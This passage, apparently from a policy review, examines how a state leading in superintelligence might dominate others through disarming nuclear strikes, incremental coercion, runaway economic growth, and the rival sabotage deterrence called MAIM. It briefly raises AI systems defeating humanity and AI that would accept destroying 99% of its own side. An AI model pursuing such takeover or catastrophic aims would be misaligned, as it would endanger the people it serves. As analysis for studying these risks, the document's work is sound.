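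Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion depends on the assumption that threatened countries can adapt about as fast as AI produces new ways to threaten them. The assumption is reasonable if the leader has to build vast networks of ocean sensors or interceptors, because rivals would see the construction and have years to respond. It is weaker if the breakthrough is software that extracts more from data the leader already collects, because a rival might not learn of it until the attack. Winter-Levy raises this possibility, and both say that a very rapid jump in AI could change their view, though they expect armies and governments to remain slow even then.

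Fearon relies more on the attacker's doubt than on the defender's speed. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. He therefore thinks that even a superintelligence could not produce a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success, and that leaders would not risk their cities without one. Some things would remain unpredictable however intelligent the AI was. For example, it could not know beforehand which plan a general would pick by tossing a coin in private. Fearon makes exceptions for AI that could control people's minds and for countries that have deployed their weapons carelessly.

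The threat of nuclear retaliation is more likely to deter a cautious ruler than a reckless or badly informed one. Frightened officials might tell a dictator that an attack had a 99% chance of success when nobody really knew. People also disagree about whether anyone can judge the limits of what a superintelligence could do. Fearon objects that we cannot discuss policy if we may imagine any capability. Rendall and colleagues reply, in effect, that we may indeed be in that position, like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

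Pimpale's forecast holds only if the rival cannot get similar AI before the leader finishes building. The American government optimistically estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system, would take three years. A rival six to nine months behind, as China is now, would have the same design tools long before then, though it might have fewer chips to run them on. The danger Pimpale describes would arise only if the leader lengthened its lead, built much faster than governments do today, or faced a country with no serious AI industry.

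*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that any leader is unlikely to be certain enough to launch a disarming strike, but that nuclear states without strong AI would probably still lose their independence eventually. Their weapons would give them time, which helps only if they can use it to develop better AI and better-protected weapons. On this view, China is probably safe because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and army would gradually become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers are even more vulnerable because they have few warheads and depend more on trade.

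Economic failure may bring down a government without giving anyone else control of the country. The essay assumes that a country can lose its independence by falling far enough behind, even with its weapons intact, and cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of competing with the United States. But the United States did not rule Russia afterwards, and Russia kept enough warheads to deter it. North Korea has survived an even larger gap. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its output, as Winter-Levy points out, and still cannot make it disarm.

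Amodei's doubts about deterrence are easiest to defend in the case that Pimpale and the essay both consider, where one country has very strong AI and its rival has almost none. For the two countries currently leading in AI, Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon make the stronger argument. A country would still have several ways to gain power over others without destroying their nuclear weapons.

### Coercion in small steps

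A country's threat to destroy its enemy's cities is credible when it faces conquest, but hardly anyone would believe the threat in a dispute over a fishing ground or a trade rule. The leading state could exploit this by making a series of demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. In the essay's example, the United States tries to separate Taiwan from China, using overwhelming conventional forces in the region and propaganda to persuade Chinese officials that they could not win. Meanwhile, untraceable sabotage might slow the rival's economy and research.

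Each demand would be a risk for the leading state, because it could not know which one would go too far. If each carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, the combined risk of twenty demands is 33%. If AI could predict the other government's reactions well enough to cut the risk to 0.2% per demand, the combined risk would be 4%. According to the same essay, AI probably could not manipulate leaders at will, because they would have their own AI advisers, which would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. A ruler who depended on the leading state's AI systems would not have that protection.

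Winter-Levy finds that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have seldom made nuclear powers give way on anything important to them. But nuclear powers have also put up with attacks that planners might once have expected to bring a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine damaged its bombers. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. An aggressor might conclude that it could gradually destroy a rival's nuclear forces with conventional weapons until too few were left to deter it.

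### Countries without nuclear weapons

More than half of the world's people live in countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States itself. They expect a country that leads in AI to win proxy wars and dominate its region, even if its nuclear rivals remain safe at home. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

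This would leave an aggressor with a great deal to take. Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, and Liberman argues that a ruthless occupier gains most from rich industrial societies like these. An aggressor could add such countries' factories and workers to its own without directly attacking a nuclear power, much as Qin grew by taking land from its weaker neighbours.

All three are American allies, and the United States promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It keeps an estimated 100 to 120 bombs in Europe for that purpose. A promise to risk one's own cities for another country is less believable than a threat to retaliate if those cities are attacked, and the American promise would be worthless if the United States were the aggressor. Britain would also have a problem in that case, because its submarines carry American-made missiles. European governments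 have begun to prepare for a less reliable America. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and Germany has discussed being protected by both. Other countries might build their own bombs if they saw a conqueror coming, but they would need to finish before it attacked.

### Rulers who would accept losses

Analysts disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal is pointless because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American governments have long followed a policy of damage limitation instead, on the grounds that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. On that view, an AI that raises the share of the arsenal destroyed in a first strike from 80% to 95% has real military value.

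How strongly a nuclear arsenal deters an attack depends on what the attacking ruler cares about. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler values the present situation at 1 and world dominance at 1.25, and that each warhead that lands subtracts 0.2. An attack is then worthwhile only if the ruler expects no more than 1.25 warheads to land on average, which means stopping 99.4% of a 200-warhead retaliation. If the ruler cares a tenth as much about the victims, each warhead subtracts only 0.02, so 12.5 can land and stopping 94% is enough. The same arsenal could therefore deter one government and not another.

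Automation could make rulers more willing to risk nuclear retaliation. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and skilled work has selfish reasons to protect them, even if it faces no elections. Those reasons would weaken if machines did the work. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines AI systems that would accept the destruction of 99% of their own side, since copies elsewhere could rebuild. But human rulers are harder to replace, and a rival could target them, their datacentres and their power stations instead of cities. Enough nuclear explosions might also ruin the climate for everyone, including the winner.

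### The danger of a strike that would fail

Fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if the strike is impossible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack first, while it still has one. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns of the same risk. Rendall and colleagues expect such fears to make states quick to attack in a crisis.

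Governments would have little reliable information about a rival's AI. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that proved the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear bomb. The Modern War Institute's article points out that nothing similar would reveal the first superintelligence. Uncertainty could make governments more careful, since an attacker would not know what it faced either. But a government that fears being disarmed has the most reason to assume the worst.

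A nuclear-armed rival could also protect its deterrent in ways that make an accidental war more likely. It could let more junior officers order a launch, or fire its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack. China appears to be preparing to launch on warning. According to the American defence department, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The most extreme step is automatic retaliation. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch immediately and automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Several governments have promised to keep a "human in the loop", but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it.

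Small increases in the yearly risk of an accidental launch add up over time. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch over thirty years is about 3%. If new alert measures raise the risk to 1% a year, that chance rises to about 26%. The leading state would face this danger too, whether or not it had planned a first strike.

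## Outgrowing the rest of the world: the economic route

A leading state might be able to dominate the rest of the world without fighting. If its economy grew much faster than all the others for long enough, it would own most of the world's factories, robots and computing power, and the remaining countries would be too weak to resist it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out how AI might make this possible. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading state.

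### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects AGI, together with robots that can do physical work, to raise growth rates.

Today, a country that doubles its machines soon runs short of people to operate them, because it cannot buy more people with its extra output. With AGI, it could buy chips and robots to do the work, so machines and labour would double together. Some of the new workers would do research that made the others more productive, so each doubling would come sooner than the last.

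In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, then d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², and integrating from a starting output of *Y*₀ gives Davidson's equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose that one bloc starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, that they do not trade or copy each other, and that *k* is 1/6000.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Its growth per year | Smaller bloc's output | Its growth per year | Larger bloc's share |
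|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 2% | 60 | 1% | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | 118 | 2% | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so a real economy would have to leave this path earlier, when energy or materials ran short. Davidson's argument only requires growth to become very fast before then, with output doubling every couple of years. Most of the change comes late, with the larger bloc gaining only seven percentage points in the first 50 years but twelve in the last nine. Meanwhile, nobody has attacked the smaller bloc, and its output has nearly tripled.

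A state with such a lead would not have the numerical disadvantage that defeated Germany and Japan. Under the linear law, a state with 86% of the world's resources could match the rest of the world combined even if its weapons were only a sixth as good.

### Computing power as population

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has estimated how many workers a developer could have on finishing the first human-level system. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both amounts, and assuming the system arrived around 2036, Karnofsky calculated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. Karnofsky was asking whether AI systems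 could defeat humanity, but a government that controlled the copies would have just as many workers.

Better software would increase those numbers. A state that halved the computing power each AI worker needs could run twice as many on the same chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If its software were also four times as efficient, it could run about 28 times as many AI workers as China. AI workers could also earn money to buy more chips. A workforce of 300 million that doubled every year would reach 4.8 billion after four years, close to the number of working-age people in the world.

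In the earlier calculations, a state had to make up for small numbers with high quality. Here, a lead in quality lets it add workers by copying a program. But these workers can only do what a person could do at a computer. Digging, welding and carrying would still require robots, which take much longer to make than copies of a program.

### Trade and the need for half the world

Countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded as a single bloc, the American share would fall to about 5% by year 72 under the same formula. But if they were fifteen sealed-off economies, each producing 5% of world output, the American share would rise to more than 60% by year 200. A leader would therefore benefit from preventing its rivals from trading with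 one another, much as Qin benefited from breaking up its rivals' alliances.

To outgrow a united rest of the world, a state first needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. By his figures, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. That comparison depends heavily on the starting date. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's share rose threefold between 1700 and 1870, from nearly 3% to about 9%. A threefold rise relative to everyone else would take the United States only to about half.

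China might pass the threshold instead, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so Davidson considers a bloc more likely to succeed than a single country. A bloc led by a techno-authoritarian state would need partners willing to help it become dominant.

Outgrowing the rest of the world would be much easier for a large state than for a single company, a case Davidson also considers. A company with $1 trillion of factories and equipment would need to exceed the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally estimated that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year, although he later thought faster growth more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine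 years. A state that began with a quarter of the world's capital would only need to triple it to match everyone else's, which would take about 19 months at the same rate if everyone else's capital did not grow.

### Foreign suppliers, later splits and doubtful economists

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also replace its foreign suppliers gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

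This reply assumes that the damage would fall evenly. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 27, the leader would have 43% of the combined output and would no longer be on course to outgrow them. Suppliers could also bargain. In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson suggested that ASML might refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo thought a state or company with superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it or lure away its suppliers.

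Another objection is that a winning bloc might split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might prefer that no bloc try. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid a breakaway. An autocrat's allies would have more reason to worry, since nothing would stop the autocrat from discarding them.

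Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. New technology has usually needed people to work alongside it, and any task that still needs them can limit total output. If people must do a tenth of the work, making the other nine tenths instantaneous raises output at most tenfold. Davidson avoids this limit by assuming that machines can do physical as well as mental work. His argument is therefore much weaker for today's AI, which has advanced faster than robotics.

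### How much leaks to the followers

Davidson finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. They can take apart a robot or copy a model by distillation. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing at the time of use, made similar models easier for others to build.

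A small change to the growth equation shows how damaging this could be. Suppose each bloc's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction of the other bloc's, because each can use some of the other's discoveries. The table shows how much the larger bloc would have to grow to raise its share from 60% to 86%.

| Fraction of the other bloc's output that counts | Growth the larger bloc needs |
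|---|---|
| None | 10-fold |
| A quarter | 29-fold |
| Half | 250-fold |
| Three quarters | about 156,000-fold |
| All | It never gets there |

The larger bloc pulls away early if the blocs learn little from each other, but if most discoveries spread, it would probably reach the physical limits of growth first.

Keeping its discoveries to itself would be expensive for the United States. AI supplies mental labour, which is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, and most of those are abroad. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, and German factories would then build many of the new robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson thinks it might do so to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government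 and the economy. The spread of technology abroad is therefore a weaker safeguard against a techno-authoritarian state, whose rulers can ignore the companies and citizens that would lose money.

Kokotajlo doubts that followers could copy quickly enough even if the leader sold abroad. Engineers and spies work at human speed, so he thinks a leader whose research ran 100 times faster would have moved on before they finished copying. He adds that few people would know the secrets once AI did the research. Davidson replied that followers would also have AI, which would speed up copying. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's might be far too slow.

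Davidson largely accepted this for the most extreme case. If AI improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, Davidson guessed that a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But software progress would eventually slow, and Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories would still take years, Germany could catch up. Kokotajlo expects software progress and factory building to overlap, so that the leader would already own more than half of the useful machinery by then. They therefore disagree about how soon the factories would start to multiply after the software improves.

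Kokotajlo also gives less weight to where factories are located. Although Germany could tax American-owned robots on its soil, he compares them to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies.

### Resources beyond the Earth

Even a leader that kept its secrets would eventually run out of things to discover, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that it could stay ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a state that had temporarily reached 90% of world output might capture 90% of the rest. It would then keep that share permanently, even if everyone's technology became equal.

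It is less clear that a state could use space to become dominant in the first place. A state with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources in space, unless the first to arrive could keep the others out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to claim territory in space, but no one could enforce it against the only state able to get there in force.

### RAND's model of lasting leads

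In the RAND study of decisive economic advantage, Tobias Sytsma modelled a leader and a follower and asked when the gap between them would grow without further luck or effort. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI. When both sides have enough hardware, and after any initial head start has faded, the model comes down to two equations:

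d*x*/d*t* = *βz* − *mx* and d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *nz*

Copying closes the quality gap at the rate *m*, and the gap in use closes at the rate *n*. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves it (*β*), and better AI leads to wider use (*ρ*). If *m* and *n* are positive, the gaps keep growing whenever *βρ* is greater than *mn*. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *m* and *n* are both 0.2 and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so *βρ* is 0.81, *mn* is 0.04, and the leader pulls away. In another, *m* and *n* are both 0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1, and the lead disappears. The gaps also grow if *m* is negative, which means that better AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it.

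A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but the leader can spend its extra income on more chips and turn the shortage into a barrier for the follower. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, that people keep control of it, and that nobody responds with new alliances or war.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the other values at random from wide ranges. The table gives the share of runs in which the gap tends to close and the share in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

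| Initial head start | Gap tends to close | 100-fold gap, if investment adjusts quickly | 100-fold gap, if it adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the gap was growing but still small, with the leader's income only about 30% higher on average after 20 years.

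These percentages are poor guides to the real odds because they depend on the chosen ranges. Sytsma let *m* vary evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five runs in eight had self-improving AI from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 were in this group. The gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs that started with self-improving AI and about 5% of the others. The limit of −0.5 is itself partly a guess. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the wider economy, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. In the model, reaching a 100-fold gap depends heavily on self-improvement but doesn't strictly require it.

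A follower's chances of stopping the leader also depended heavily on whether AI could improve itself. Sytsma introduced countermeasures once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The stronger package restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Trying to keep the leader's products out of other countries' markets prevented that gap in only 19% and 1% of cases, respectively. Acting sooner helped, so a leader benefits if its growth looks harmless for years.

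### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals could do more than restrict trade. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also think states would behave this way anyway, because any great power would act to stop a rival from acquiring the means to destroy it.

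The milder forms of sabotage would be cyberattacks on training runs and paying criminals to cut a datacentre's cables. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists harsher ones: assassinating researchers, firing missiles at datacentres, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics. Delaney considers the case where the United States leads and China tries to stop it, but notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

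Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. The first is that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney gives a 70% chance. The second, at 60%, is that China sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by six months. The third, also at 60%, is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it holds back an American bid. By the same estimates, there is a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

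*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws a similar warning from the arguments for racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, every rival has reason to attack before a state finishes building it. A racing state escapes this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or believe they can win the race themselves.

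### What rivals can see and when they would act

A threat to stop a rival's dangerous project works only if the state making the threat can tell that the project exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Satellites can find a large datacentre, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or designing a better AI. Delaney is more optimistic about observation, because American companies' security is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. Even a government that knew exactly what a new system could do might misjudge how it would affect the balance of power.

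The rival also has to decide what would justify an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence needs red lines that others can monitor and understand, as well as the ability and will to carry out the threat. One possible line is training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the runaway progress people fear.

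A leader could exploit this by adding computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what would get a Russian aircraft shot down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Small acts of sabotage could also show the leader where the limits are.

These replies are least convincing for a state that is simply outgrowing everyone. In the two-bloc example, the larger bloc's share rises by a seventh of a percentage point a year for the first half-century, which is too slow for anyone to start a war over. By the time the danger is clear, the leader's AI is spread through its whole economy, and disabling it would mean attacking power stations, factories and hospitals as well as a few laboratories.

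Sabotage might also start the war it was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a deterrence regime to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and they consider eventual escalation quite plausible if states keep threatening each other. They add that an uncontrolled race makes war more likely too. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, were sceptical of the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects in any case, and that agreed safeguards could make the situation more stable.

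One such safeguard is to build datacentres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Another is to leave them somewhat open to foreign spies and hackers, so that a worried rival would not need to use missiles. A government that thought it was winning would be reluctant to do either, and a state bent on domination would do the opposite.

### Reassuring rivals

In their 2026 paper *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest propose that the United States avoid an attack in a different way, by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. The paper calls the rivals' fear "trampling".

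Partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks that attacking the leader's datacentres has a 60% chance of stopping the leader and a 10% chance of causing a ruinous war. If it regards ruin and the loss of its independence as equally bad, attacking is the better choice when it thinks the chance of being trampled is above about 16%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 70% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the leader will get it, and a 50% chance that the leader would then use it to trample others. The combined risk is about 25%, so the rival attacks. If the leader's promises reduce the chance that it would use the advantage this way to 30%, the combined risk falls to 15% and the rival waits.

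Making such promises believable is hard. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today could be trivial to one with superintelligence, and that a peaceful government may become aggressive, or be replaced, once domination is within reach. Spending money to show goodwill doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend just as much while it waited.

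They prefer penalties that apply only if the leader breaks its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after an American attack. Developers could train models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could take back more control over the decision to go to war. More speculatively, engineers might design weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Each idea has gaps. The leader might recapture the chips by force, and rivals would have trouble confirming that it had no secret datacentre running a model not trained to respect sovereignty.

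Patell and Guest wrote for the United States as it is now, with elections, courts and a legislature that can embarrass a president. A techno-authoritarian state would find it harder to reassure anyone, because its ruler could rewrite a model's instructions or dismiss an official who objected. To do so, it might depend almost entirely on chips or other assets held abroad.

States could also agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning, given the dangers of war and of losing control of the AI, and races only because it expects the others to. If so, inspections that prove everyone is complying would be enough. Amodei moved some way towards this view in September 2026, when he called for slowing the improvement of AI models and for an effort to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson,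 *AIpocalypse Now*, 2026). But a ruler who valued world domination above shared safety would still cheat if the inspectors could be fooled.

A promise not to oppress anyone would not protect other countries from being outgrown either. Patell and Guest describe outgrowing and out-innovating rivals as an attractive alternative to ruling them by force. A state could keep every such promise while its share of world output rose from 60% to 98%. The others would then depend on the goodwill of its current government and every later one. To protect them from this, the leader would have to share enough of its technology for them to keep up.
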